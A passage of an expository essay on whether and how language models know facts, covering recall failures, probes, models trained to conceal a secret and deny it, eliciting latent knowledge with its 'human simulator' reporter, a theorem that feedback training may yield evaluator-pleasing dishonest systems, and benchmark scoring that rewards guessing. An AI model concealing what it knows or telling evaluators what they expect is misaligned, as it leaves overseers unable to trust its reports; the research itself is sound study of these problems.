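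Part of this gap comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of two tasks, but as known only if it passes four. A model with a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others, would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but know only 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%, even though recall is no harder for it than encoding. If the chance were 80% for rarer facts, it would encode 96% of them and know 41%. Calderon and colleagues report a similar pattern for Gemini 3 Pro, which had encoded rare facts almost as often as popular ones (94.5% against 99.5%) but recalled them much less often (63.3% against 84.6% of those it had encoded). A model's results on different questions about the same fact are not independent, so the definitions probably explain less of the gap than this calculation suggests.

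They also found that, in models built to reason before answering, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models could not otherwise recall, but only 5–20% of the facts that were not encoded. This supports their view that the models had trouble retrieving facts they had stored. But a model may have missed the standard for recalling an encoded fact by one question out of four, in which case reasoning had to correct only one answer.

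In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) tested recall by starting a model's reply with the first token of the right answer and letting the model continue. They tested 16 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on English questions whose answers had at least two tokens. Supplying the right first token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors, while a random first token lowered accuracy.

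A hint carries information, so someone who hears that the host of the 1900 Olympics begins with P may guess Paris without having known it. To control for this, the researchers paired questions that called for the same type of answer, such as a place, and tried each question with both the first token of its own answer and the first token of its partner's. The model had assigned the two tokens in each pair roughly equal probability as the start of an answer. The researchers used only questions for which the correct first token was not among the model's likely candidates.

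The four models in this test dropped their original answers about as often after the wrong hint as after the right one. But they continued the right beginning more confidently than the wrong one in 60–67% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance. This is some evidence of recognition, though partial knowledge could also explain the result. For example, a model that has learned only that an author was Swedish may be more confident when continuing a Swedish name.

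This kind of recognition did little to help the models find answers on their own. When Sok and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B try 36 possible first characters without a hint, accuracy rose only a little. The model usually continued its own wrong beginning more confidently than the right one.

If a model doesn't state an answer because recall failed, we can say "it knew" in the ordinary sense, as we do of the woman who could not think of the actor's name. The claim is strongest when the model produces the answer under better conditions, such as when the question is reworded or the model has time to reason. It is weaker when only a trained probe can pick out the answer, because the model's behavior may not depend at all on the ranking the probe finds.

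### Sensitivity and threshold

Models can also answer badly when they have nothing to retrieve, or when they have retrieved the right fact. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared probe results with answers in six base models, which are trained only to predict text, and in the same models after post-training, the later stages that turn them into assistants.

Laubrock analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which distinguishes two ways of judging badly. Suppose that a model has to mark statements "True" or "False". Its preference for "True" is

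*v* = ln P("True") − ln P("False"),

and it answers "True" when *v* is above a threshold of 0. Sensitivity is how well *v* separates true statements from false ones, wherever the threshold is. For example, let *v* average −1 for true statements and −3 for false ones, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 around each average. The model will call 84% of the true statements false, but the fault lies in its threshold. If the threshold were −2, the model would be right 84% of the time. If the averages were instead −3 for true statements and −1 for false ones, no threshold would help, because the false statements would tend to get the higher scores.

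The measure of sensitivity is

*d*′ = √2 · *z*(AUROC),

where *z* turns a probability into the corresponding point on the standard normal curve. A *d*′ of 0 is chance, and a negative *d*′ means that the scores tend to be in reverse order. In the example, *d*′ is 2 with the original averages and −2 with the reversed ones.

Laubrock asked models about negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." The highest *d*′ the test could measure was 4.54. Probes reached this maximum in every base model and reached or came close to it after post-training. The table shows *d*′ for some of the models' own answers.

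| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus 1.5 8B | −0.88 | 4.54 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.80 | 3.10 |
| OLMo 3 7B Think | 4.54 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.54 | 4.54 |

The Apertus base model's answers were worse than chance, with an AUROC of about 0.27, and the OLMo 2 base model's were weak. Both models also answered "False" almost every time, so their thresholds were badly placed too. Post-training greatly improved both models' answers. Qwen3 had no such problem to fix, and post-training made OLMo 3 slightly worse.

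The probes do not show that Apertus and OLMo 2 represented the truth of each statement but answered incorrectly. Every statement in the set contained "not", so a probe trained on these statements could score perfectly by detecting whether the city and country belong together and reversing the result, even if the model had ignored the "not".

Another of Laubrock's results suggests that this is what happened. In both base models, probes trained on ordinary statements tended to score false negated statements above true ones, with a *d*′ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. After fine-tuning on example dialogues, an early stage of post-training, similar probes tended to score the true ones higher. The base models had apparently learned where Bokaro is, but they may not have worked out whether the statement "Bokaro is not in China" was true.

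To find out what the fine-tuning had changed, Laubrock copied hidden states from the fine-tuned models into the base models. In OLMo 2, copying only the states for the words of the statement, at layer 12 of 32, produced 82% of the improvement. Fine-tuning had therefore changed how this model represented the statement. In Apertus, copying those states never produced more than 23%, while copying the states at the positions after the statement, where the model prepares its answer, produced nearly all of the improvement by layer 10. The fault in Apertus was therefore mostly in readout, which here includes combining the geography with "not".

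### Was this text written by an AI?

Post-training made the models worse at a different judgment, telling human text from AI text. Laubrock asked the same models whether a person or an AI had written German chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries. Probes separated human from AI text well, with a median *d*′ of 1.35 for the chats, 2.66 for the newspaper segments and 3.70 for the textbook summaries. The models' own answers were often close to chance, and many were below it. With an identical prompt, post-training lowered the *d*′ of the answers by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56), and *d*′ fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. When the question came before the text, the average fall was similar but not statistically significant.

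Post-training also affected the threshold. If the stated share of AI texts in the prompt is 80% instead of 20%, an ideal judge should raise the log-odds of answering "AI" by ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77 for every text. The base models raised them by only 0.18 to 1.40. After post-training, five of the six models raised them by 3.67 to 10.93, more than the information justified.

The probes' good performance does not show that the models knew who had written the texts. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did at least as well, so the information was on the surface of the text. A model that processes the text will carry that information, much as a tree stump carries information about past rainfall. Probes trained on the newspaper segments also ranked the chat messages in reverse, so there was no single internal sign of AI authorship.

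A small amount of training was enough to connect this information to the answers. Laubrock fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without another 1,994 correctly labelled judgments of news texts. Adding the judgments raised *d*′ from −0.06 to 2.18 on the newspaper segments and from −0.12 to 1.39 on the textbook summaries, but lowered it from 0.04 to −0.58 on the chats. The features that mark news as AI-written indicate human writing in chat messages, and the model seems to have applied them the same way to both. The probes suggested that the model's representation of the texts had hardly changed.

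Before this training, the model had the information it needed to learn the difference. To say that it already knew which texts came from an AI, we would need evidence that the information affected its behavior, such as how it continued or edited the texts.

### Trained to use a fact and deny it

Researchers know why some models withhold information, because they trained them to do so. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of model to use a piece of information without revealing it.

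One version of Gemma 2 9B learned from 500 questions about subjects such as health and lifestyle, with answers that suited a user of one gender, such as a woman. No training text stated the user's gender, and other examples taught the model to deny knowing it. Another version of Gemma learned to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", without saying it, and the word never appeared in its training conversations. A version of Llama 3.3 70B learned to follow instructions written in Base64, a way of encoding text as strings of characters, without revealing their content, such as a request to reply in Polish.

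The researchers then tested whether the models used the secrets they concealed. The first model had to answer new two-option questions where the better option depended on the user's gender. The second had to give hints about a word of its choice, to test whether it would choose the secret one. The third had to follow encoded instructions it had not seen before. All three did about as well as the original models did when given the secret in the prompt. The most effective ways to extract the secrets were to write the start of the model's reply or to have the model write the user's side of the conversation, but methods that read its hidden states also helped.

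These models are better candidates for unstated belief than a model whose right answer only a probe can find, because the concealed information guides what they do. The first model's belief would still not be knowledge. It treats every user as a woman, so its belief is false when the user is a man. When the user is a woman, the belief is true by luck, like the guess that the sculptor Halla was born in Reykjavík, because the model would have assumed the same about a man. The model may not even have a belief about the user. It could have learned to give advice that suits women without representing the user's gender internally, as with the chess program's early queen moves.

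The secret word is a better case for knowledge. Training made "gold" the secret word, so the model is right about it, and not by luck. A collection of habits could also produce its hints, but a model that can complete a sentence beginning "My secret is" has more than a habit of hinting.

When a model gives a denial because it was trained to, the denial is weak evidence of what the model represents, since the model would have given the same one whether or not it had learned the fact. The denial also does not show that the model judged its own words to be false.

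### Representations without words

A model may also be unable to put what it represents into words. According to Laubrock, Wes Gurnee and colleagues identified in 2026 a small subspace of representations that a model is able to verbalize, and post-training shapes what that subspace contains. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of possible hidden states, so any hidden state *h* can be split into a part inside it and a part outside:

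*h* = *h*ᵢₙ + *h*ₒᵤₜ.

If the model's reports depended only on *h*ᵢₙ, two states that differed only in *h*ₒᵤₜ would lead to the same report, even if they led to different actions. Asking the model would not reveal the difference, even if the question were well worded and the answer honest.

Othello-GPT is an extreme case because it can output only the names of squares. It cannot state whose disc is on E6, although it uses that information to predict legal moves. A language model has words for almost everything people talk about, but it may be unable to translate a particular internal state into the right words, or it may have learned a distinction that people have no word for.

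This kind of silence is weak evidence against belief. A mouse that runs straight to the food in a familiar maze cannot describe the route, yet few people would conclude that it does not know where the food is. But whoever attributes a belief to the system has to put it into words, and those words may fit badly, as "black" and "white" did for Othello-GPT.

### Why the model might say "Sydney"

The model that answers "Sydney" uses the word "Canberra" in itineraries, so it has the word, but it may have trouble recalling that Canberra is the capital. In that case, rewording the question or letting the model reason first should sometimes produce the right answer, and the model should usually agree when somebody suggests Canberra. It would then be fair to say that the model knew the capital but could not recall it.

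If the model still chooses "Sydney" when given both cities, but some internal state favours Canberra, the error may be in the readout. In that case, whether the model knew the answer depends on whether that state also guides other tasks, such as the tour of the world's capitals.

The developers might also have trained the model to say "Sydney", perhaps as an experiment. A copy saved before that training should give the right answer. If the trained model still plans the tour correctly, this is good evidence that it knows the capital and has learned to say something else. If no test gets the model to treat Canberra as the capital, the simplest explanation is that it never learned this.

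## Training a system to report what it knows

The tests for the Canberra case work because the tester already knows Australia's capital. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) asks how to train a system to report what it knows when people can't check the answer. In a talk of the same name, Paul Christiano gave the example of a model that predicts the next frame of a video. The model may infer the positions and velocities of the objects in the video, though it outputs only pictures.

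### The guarded diamond

Christiano and colleagues imagine a vault that protects a diamond from thieves. A computer controls the vault's devices, and people can see the diamond only through a camera. A trained network, the predictor, takes the footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The computer searches through many sequences and carries out the one whose predicted footage people would rate best.

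Some action sequences keep the diamond safe, but others let a thief take it and leave a fake, or hang a photograph of it in front of the camera. Their predicted footage looks just as good, so the search may well select one of them. More cameras would help, but a sufficiently elaborate plan could produce misleading footage on those too.

To predict that the camera will still show a diamond after a theft, the predictor must somehow take the fake or the photograph into account. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal states to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?"

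### Two reporters with the same training record

The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask it about situations that people fully understand, such as a theft in plain view, and reward correct answers. Developers would then hope that it also answers correctly about situations too complicated for people to follow. But two very different reporters could get a perfect score in this training.

The direct translator puts into words what the predictor's states represent about the diamond. The human simulator instead infers from the predicted footage what a person watching it would conclude, and gives that as its answer.

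| What happens | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| the diamond stays in the room | yes | yes |
| a thief takes it in plain view | no | no |
| a thief takes it and leaves a perfect fake | no | yes |

The training examples resemble the first two cases, where both reporters answer correctly. Adding the third case would make things worse if people labelled it from the footage, because they would label it "yes" and the human simulator would reproduce their mistake.

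The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses rewarding reporters for being sensitive to what is really happening. If two situations produce identical footage, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen, the human simulator has to give the same answers in both. But a reporter could be sensitive without being accurate if its answers varied with some irrelevant hidden difference, such as the thief's shoe size.

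Another approach is to penalise complicated reporters. The human simulator needs a model of how people reason, while the direct translator might only need to look up the diamond in the predictor's model. But a bigger predictor may need a more complicated translation, while human reasoning stays the same. If the predictor is big enough, the penalty could favour the human simulator.

Christiano and colleagues also considered penalising reporters that rely on the last steps of the predictor's calculation. The predictor works out the footage last, so the human simulator would need those steps. However, suppose that a thief first rigs the camera to show the diamond whatever happens, and will steal it only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor has worked out that the camera is rigged, it is clear that people will believe the diamond is safe, but working out whether the thief takes it may take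 much longer. A reporter that answers "yes" as soon as it finds either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so would therefore finish sooner than the direct translator.

These arguments don't show that training would produce a bad reporter. Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that would work however the predictor worked, so they rejected a proposal if they could describe one plausible case in which it failed. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that such a method exists.

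### Matching a sentence to a different model of the world

The predictor may have no variable for whether the diamond is in the room. When the Alignment Research Center announced the 2021 report in *ARC's first technical report*, it described the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's. Christiano and colleagues use the term "ontology mismatch" for a difference between the categories of the two models.

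In a simple case, the predictor represents what is at each position (*x*, *y*, *z*), while a person thinks of the diamond as being in the room, in a thief's bag or abroad. If *R* is the set of positions in the room, the translation is

"The diamond is in the room" is true ⇔ there is a diamond at some (*x*, *y*, *z*) in *R*.

This still assumes that the predictor represents diamonds. If it represents only atoms, the translator also has to specify which arrangements of carbon atoms count as a diamond.

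Christiano and colleagues give a more detailed example using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if it has two or three live neighbours, and a dead cell becomes live if it has exactly three. The predictor represents individual cells, but people see only how many cells are alive in each large block of the grid. They explain the changing totals using a few kinds of object, such as a five-cell object that moves diagonally.

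The predictor is uncertain about the cells, so it gives a probability to each possible history *h* of the grid. When somebody asks whether the object is at place *l* at time *t*, the direct translator computes

P(object at *l* at *t*) = Σ P(*h*),

summing over the histories in which the cells at *l* form the object's pattern at *t*. The human simulator instead works out the totals that people would see in each history and what they would infer from them. The translator has to specify every cell in the pattern, so it grows with the size of the object, while people's description of how the object behaves may grow much more slowly. This is how a preference for simple reporters could favour the human simulator.

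The right translation is clear in this example because Christiano and colleagues invented both models. For a trained network, they admit that they can't say precisely what the translation should do. They suggest that both the predictor's model and the person's model correspond to reality, so a correct translation would go from the first model to reality and from there to the second. On the possible-worlds account, if the predictor's state leaves open the worlds in *S*, and the diamond is in the room in the worlds in *P*, the correct report is

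- "yes" if every world in *S* is in *P*;
- "no" if no world in *S* is in *P*; and
- "uncertain" otherwise.

This defines a correct translation but doesn't provide a way to find *S*. Checking the reporter's answers in easy cases isn't enough, because the human simulator passes that check too. *Prizes for ELK proposals* describes the human simulator as another map between the two models, one that translates the observations correctly and fills in everything else by human inference.

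Researchers could also test a translation by changing the predictor's states, as they did with Othello-GPT. Suppose they alter the state that a reporter reads as "the stone on the pedestal is a fake". If the reading is right, the predictor should change its prediction of what the camera would show if somebody tested the stone.

A correct translation sometimes depends on how a situation came about. Christiano and colleagues imagine a system that represents only physical fields, and a person who asks it whether a chair is the same one as a minute ago. The system should answer "yes" if nothing has happened to the chair. If somebody has swapped it for an identical one, the system would be wrong to say that it looks the same because nobody has touched it, even though the fields may be almost exactly as they were.

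Some human categories don't match anything real. Suppose people think miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and they ask a system that represents viruses whether there was miasma at a party where ten guests fell ill. Christiano and colleagues would intuitively want it to say yes if the guests had flu, because something real causes the pattern people attribute to miasma, but no if somebody had poisoned them. The "yes" would be useful, but nobody can know that miasma was present, because miasma doesn't exist. Christiano and colleagues set these cases aside to focus on ones like the diamond, where the right answer is clear.

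They expect the mismatch in real systems to be messier than in any of these examples, with states that people might not recognise as concepts. The "mine" and "yours" labels that worked for Othello-GPT are a mild case, since we can convert them to "black" and "white" if we know whose turn it is.

### What the system knew before anyone could translate it

If researchers build a correct translator and it reports that the diamond is gone, the possible-worlds and concept accounts may disagree about whether the predictor already knew this. On the possible-worlds account, the predictor already carried the proposition if its state ruled out every world in which the diamond is in the room, whether or not anyone could put this into words. On the concept account, it may have represented only a different proposition, about positions or atoms.

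The possible-worlds account again counts too much as knowledge. On this account, a predictor that represented the laws of physics and the starting position of every atom would already know everything that follows from them, even if the calculation would take centuries. Whether a translator is reporting what the predictor knows therefore depends on how much of the calculation the translator does. It is reporting the predictor's knowledge if it only checks whether the diamond's position, as computed by the predictor, is inside the room, but if it simulates the theft from the starting positions, it has worked out the answer itself.

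Christiano and colleagues list signs of knowledge without defining it. For example, some feature of the predictor's calculation should correlate reliably with the fact in question, and this correlation should help the predictor do its task. If a thief hangs a photograph in front of the camera, the predictor needs to represent the photograph to get the footage right, but it need not represent where the diamond is, because the footage no longer depends on that. By this standard, the predictor could know that something is blocking the camera without knowing whether the diamond is still there. An accurate reporter could then warn people about the camera but could not tell them where the diamond was. If the photograph might fall down, however, the diamond's location matters to the prediction again.

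### A weather reporter and unmeasured sunshine

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states the problem mathematically. In one example, a system receives measurements of temperature, rainfall and wind and answers questions about the weather, including whether the sun was shining, which nobody measured.

A variable is observable for a decision-maker if they have direct access to its value when deciding, and latent otherwise. Sunshine is latent for both the system and its developers. The system can still infer something about it, because sunshine affects the measurements. But the developers can't compare the system's answer with the actual sunshine, so the reward they give in training can't depend directly on the actual sunshine.

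Friedl and colleagues call an answer truthful if it matches the actual value of the variable, and honest if it is the system's own best guess. If *Y* is the weather, *m* the measurements and *A* the system's model of the world, the answer *y* is honest exactly when

P*ᴬ*(*Y* = *y* | *m*) ≥ P*ᴬ*(*Y* = *y*′ | *m*) for every alternative *y*′.

Suppose the only possibilities are sun and fog, the system's model gives them equal prior probability, and the measurements show a cold, dry, windless day. If the model assigns such measurements a probability of 2% on sunny days and 8% on foggy ones, the probability of sun is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.08) = 20%. The honest answer is then "foggy", even if the sun was shining.

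An honest answer can also be wrong because the system's model is bad. Friedl and colleagues compare this to a football referee who ignores his assistants' accurate signals because he mistakenly believes they have taken bribes.

A system can be honest in this sense without fully believing its answer, since its best guess can still be improbable by its own model. Friedl and colleagues accept that other definitions would suit other questions, such as a request for a probability. They also assume that the system and its developers use the same variables, so their definition doesn't cover ontology mismatch, as when a system asked about sunshine has no variable for it.

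### What the theorem rules out

Rewarding a system for true answers encourages honesty, because the system earns the most reward by giving its best guess. But a person or an automatic procedure has to judge which answers are true. Friedl and colleagues call this judge the evaluator.

If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, then under certain technical conditions every system that maximises the reward is dishonest. For example, if the evaluator assumes that every dry day is sunny, the system will earn the reward on a cold, dry day by answering "sunny", even though its own model gives sun a probability of only 20%.

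Their main theorem concerns an evaluator that makes no mistakes in training. It assumes that

1. the training rewards answers that match the evaluator's best guess;
2. the evaluator is never wrong in training;
3. the evaluator would be wrong in some conditions outside training; and
4. the training strategy is indifferent between all systems that perform optimally in training.

The strategy may then produce an "evaluation simulator", which says what the evaluator would say, instead of an honest system. This is a general version of the human simulator. Friedl and colleagues conclude that no feedback-based training strategy that depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce an honest system, even if the feedback is perfect during training.

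Suppose training uses only weather reports from a region where every dry day is sunny. An honest system and an evaluation simulator would both answer "sunny" on dry days and earn the full reward. Their answers would differ only in a region with dry, foggy days. Under the fourth assumption, the strategy may produce any system that does perfectly in training, including the evaluation simulator.

This proof relies most heavily on its fourth assumption. Friedl and colleagues call a strategy indifferent between two systems if, for all the developers know, it might produce either. A real training method may favour one of two solutions that score equally well, and the one it favours could be the honest one. A method based only on behaviour might therefore always produce honest systems without its developers being able to tell that it would.

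The theorem doesn't establish how likely failure is, so it is compatible with a method that produces an honest system 999 times out of 1,000. It also doesn't rule out methods that use internal states, since these could distinguish an honest system from an evaluation simulator that behaves identically in training. Friedl and colleagues suggest using such methods to provide feedback. But the theorem gives no reason to think these methods would work, and existing truth probes often fail on unfamiliar kinds of statement.

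### Models that answer differently for Bob

An early experiment tested whether probes could find right answers inside models that were giving wrong ones. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on each of 12 sets of questions, producing 96 "quirky" models. These models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and, when it contained "Bob", to follow a rule that often gave wrong answers.

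In one set, the models judged whether sums were correct, and Bob accepted answers whose first digit was one too high, such as 45 + 32 = 87. In another, they judged whether one sentence implied or contradicted another, and Bob's answer depended only on whether the second sentence contained a word such as "not" or "never".

Mallen and colleagues trained linear probes on prompts with Alice and tested them on prompts with Bob. In Alice's prompts, the right answer is also the answer the model has learned to give, so a probe could learn to detect either. This is much the same ambiguity as between the two reporters. Bob's prompts resolve it because the two answers can differ there, which shows which one the probe detects.

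They measured how much of the gap between Bob's answers and Alice's the probes recovered:

recovered = (AUROC − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor came from a probe trained on Bob's answers in Bob's prompts, and the ceiling from one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. It recovered 75% when trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones, with an AUROC of 0.79 compared with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87. Probes on middle layers worked best, and those on later layers sometimes matched Bob's wrong answers.

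These results are stronger evidence of knowledge for sums than for implication. To apply Bob's rule for sums, a model plausibly has to work out the right sum first, so the information that the probe finds may help produce the wrong answer. Bob's rule for implication doesn't require the right answer, so a probe may find that answer even if the model doesn't use it.

Mallen and colleagues also tried to detect untruthful answers without decoding the right ones. They recorded the typical pattern of probe scores on Alice's easy questions and flagged prompts that departed from it. The best version distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95. It did worse on three datasets where the models' answers for Alice and Bob differed less, which suggests that it responded to the change in behaviour and not only to the name "Bob".

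The experiment is less demanding than the diamond case. The models had up to 12 billion parameters and had learned from text written by people, and the questions used ordinary human categories. A good result is therefore weak evidence about whether researchers could translate the states of a system that uses different categories.

According to Mallen and colleagues, Fabien Roger and colleagues (2023) trained models on indirect measures of an outcome, then tested whether probes and fine-tuning could recover the outcome when those measures were wrong. That setup is closer to the rigged camera. Cywiński and colleagues (2025) studied models that had learned to conceal something. Friedl and colleagues still call for practical ways to train honest systems and for studies of whether honesty on easy questions carries over to hard ones.

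Researchers could use Othello-GPT for a small test of translation between different categories. They could train a reporter to label discs black or white, using only discs that have never changed colour. The reporter could get a perfect score either by translating the network's "mine" and "yours" into colours or by identifying who originally placed each disc and ignoring captures. Testing it on captured discs would show which method it had learned.

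## How evaluations turn outputs into claims about knowledge

Most public claims about what language models know come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. An evaluator counts a model's right answers and publishes a score, and people then say the model knows a lot of law or very little medicine. Getting from the answers to such a claim takes several steps, and each relies on an assumption.

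### The heating value of coke

In 2019 Fabio Petroni and colleagues turned facts from databases into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and checked whether a model's most probable word was correct. The answer had to be a single token. A model that failed on one wording might have succeeded on another, so the researchers treated the score as a lower bound on what the model knew. Their test also couldn't show when a model had no answer, because some word is always the most probable.

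Later benchmarks, such as OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024), let models answer in their own words or decline. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar test from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The recorded answer is 24.8. Getting from this question to a claim about knowledge takes five steps.

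1. An automated system writes the question from an authoritative source, and revises or discards it if it is ambiguous. Anyone who relies on the score assumes that the question has exactly one right answer and that the benchmark's makers recorded it correctly.
2. The model answers once, without tools such as web search. The evaluator assumes that the model would give much the same answer to other wordings.
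3. A second language model grades the answer. By the benchmark's rules, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that gives no figure counts as not attempted. The evaluator assumes that the grader applies these rules as a careful person would.
4. The evaluator adds up the grades. People who treat the total as a measure of how much the model knows about a field assume that the questions are a fair sample of it.
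5. Somebody concludes that the model knows, or doesn't know, the heating value of coke. The positive conclusion assumes that a right answer was not luck, as it was with the sculptor Halla's birthplace. The negative one assumes that a model with the answer would have given it.

Some of these assumptions are known to fail. For version 1.1 of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised ambiguous or erroneous questions, removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between models, and added new ones. Scores fell by 2 points on average, although no model had changed. Jackson and colleagues had deliberately chosen hard questions, so a model that gets 40% of them right may know far more than 40% of a field.

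They also decided that a single run was enough, because the totals hardly changed when they ran several models ten times. But individual answers can change while the total stays about the same, as happened when Faghih and colleagues reworded SimpleQA questions for GPT-4.1.

### What a wrong answer costs

A score also depends on how the evaluator treats guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

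Plain accuracy scoring encourages guessing. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a random guess at a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while "I don't know" scores zero. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and the tenth gave partial credit at best. Developers who tune their models to do well on such tests may be training them to guess.

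Kalai and colleagues suggest stating a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns none. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, the expected score from answering is

*q* − (1 − *q*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) = (*q* − *t*)/(1 − *t*),

which is positive exactly when *q* is greater than *t*.

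If the threshold is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper lists a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points if it answers, so it should decline. Under plain accuracy scoring, its expected score is 0.6 points, so it should answer. The two tests would therefore record different responses even though the model has the same information in both.

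AA-Omniscience deducts one point for a wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. Its net score is

100 × (right − wrong) / all questions.

The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong, but they don't specify how confident it must be. A model that takes "confident" to mean 90% sure will decline questions on which it is 70% sure, and forgo an expected 0.4 points on each. The net score therefore depends partly on how a model interprets "confident".

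When the benchmark launched in November 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the most questions correctly, at 39%. Claude 4.1 Opus answered 36% correctly but had the highest net score, 4.8, because it gave fewer wrong answers. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, which is the score for declining every question.

Scores have risen a lot since then. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 48 when version 1.1 came out on 27 October 2026. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 54, while Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%. Fable's net score is 46, so it was wrong on about 68 − 46 = 22% of questions. Carbon was wrong on 11% of the questions it did not get right. Combined with its net score, this implies that it was right on about 59% of all questions and wrong on about 5%. The last column of the table applies a penalty of 3 to the same answers.

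| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 54 | 45 |

Carbon overtakes Fable for first place when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds about half a point. The table doesn't show which model knows more. Carbon declined or only partly answered about 37% of the questions, and it would have matched Fable's accuracy if it had guessed right on about a quarter of those.

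Artificial Analysis also publishes the hallucination rate, which is the share of questions not answered correctly that the model got wrong:

wrong / (all questions − right).

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it covers only the questions a model didn't answer correctly. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently and costs 20 percent more*, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy on the original version, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. It therefore gave wrong answers to about 37% of all the questions (0.86 × 43%). A model that got 90% right and the rest wrong would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

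Artificial Analysis now counts accuracy and the hallucination rate separately in its overall ranking of models. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, accuracy has twice the weight of the hallucination rate. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and so earn a third of the available marks.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be right, and likewise for every other level:

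P(right | confidence = *r*) = *r*.

Researchers can take a model's confidence from its token probabilities or ask the model to state it. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after its initial training but less so after later reinforcement learning. They argue that initial training favours calibration because a model that consistently gave plausible statements too much or too little probability could predict its training text better by rescaling those probabilities.

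A calibrated model can still make false statements. Facts such as birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer the ones it hasn't learned. The share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how many others don't appear at all. If 20% of birthday facts appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after its initial training alone.

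The earlier example of 1,000 Icelanders shows what calibration adds to a claim of knowledge. The model remembered 400 birthplaces and answered "Reykjavík" for the other 600 people, which was right for 420 of them. Suppose one version of this model is 82% confident in every answer, and another is certain of the 400 it remembers and 70% confident in the rest. Both are right 820 times and perfectly calibrated.

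With a threshold of 0.75, the first version answers everything and scores 820 − 3 × 180 = 280. The second answers only the 400 questions it remembers and scores 400. The two versions have the same plain accuracy, but their scores with the penalty show that the second one's confidence separates memory from guesswork. That is some evidence of what Sosa calls reflective knowledge, which requires a grasp of how one came to have a belief. The method works here only because the default is right less than 75% of the time. If it were right 80% of the time, both versions would answer everything.

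Calibration helps only if the model's confidence also varies with whether it has learned the particular fact. Evaluators could check this by repeating a test with several stated confidence thresholds and comparing which answers the model withdraws.

### Is an answer an assertion?

When a person sincerely states something, listeners usually assume she believes it. Williamson holds that people should assert only what they know, which would explain why "How do you know?" is a fair response to almost any assertion. Others think people should assert only what they believe, or only what they have good reason to believe. If a model's outputs were assertions and the model followed Williamson's rule, we could infer what it knows from its answers.

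Many outputs are clearly not assertions. A model that plays a medieval astronomer and writes that the Sun goes round the Earth is no more asserting it than an actor would be. A student who must choose one of four options in an exam may write "C" without vouching for it, and so may a model. A model told to answer only if confident is closer to making an assertion, because it could have declined to answer.

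Philosophers disagree about whether current models can assert anything. Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that they cannot yet perform speech acts such as assertion. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne have proposed a middle category, proto-assertion, based on how the ability to assert develops.

Benchmarks can partly avoid this dispute. A student's guesses are not assertions, but if she is right far more often than chance, she must have some relevant information. The same inference works for a model. However, high accuracy doesn't show that the model believes each answer it gives, since that conclusion relies on treating the answer as a sincere statement.

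### "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is"

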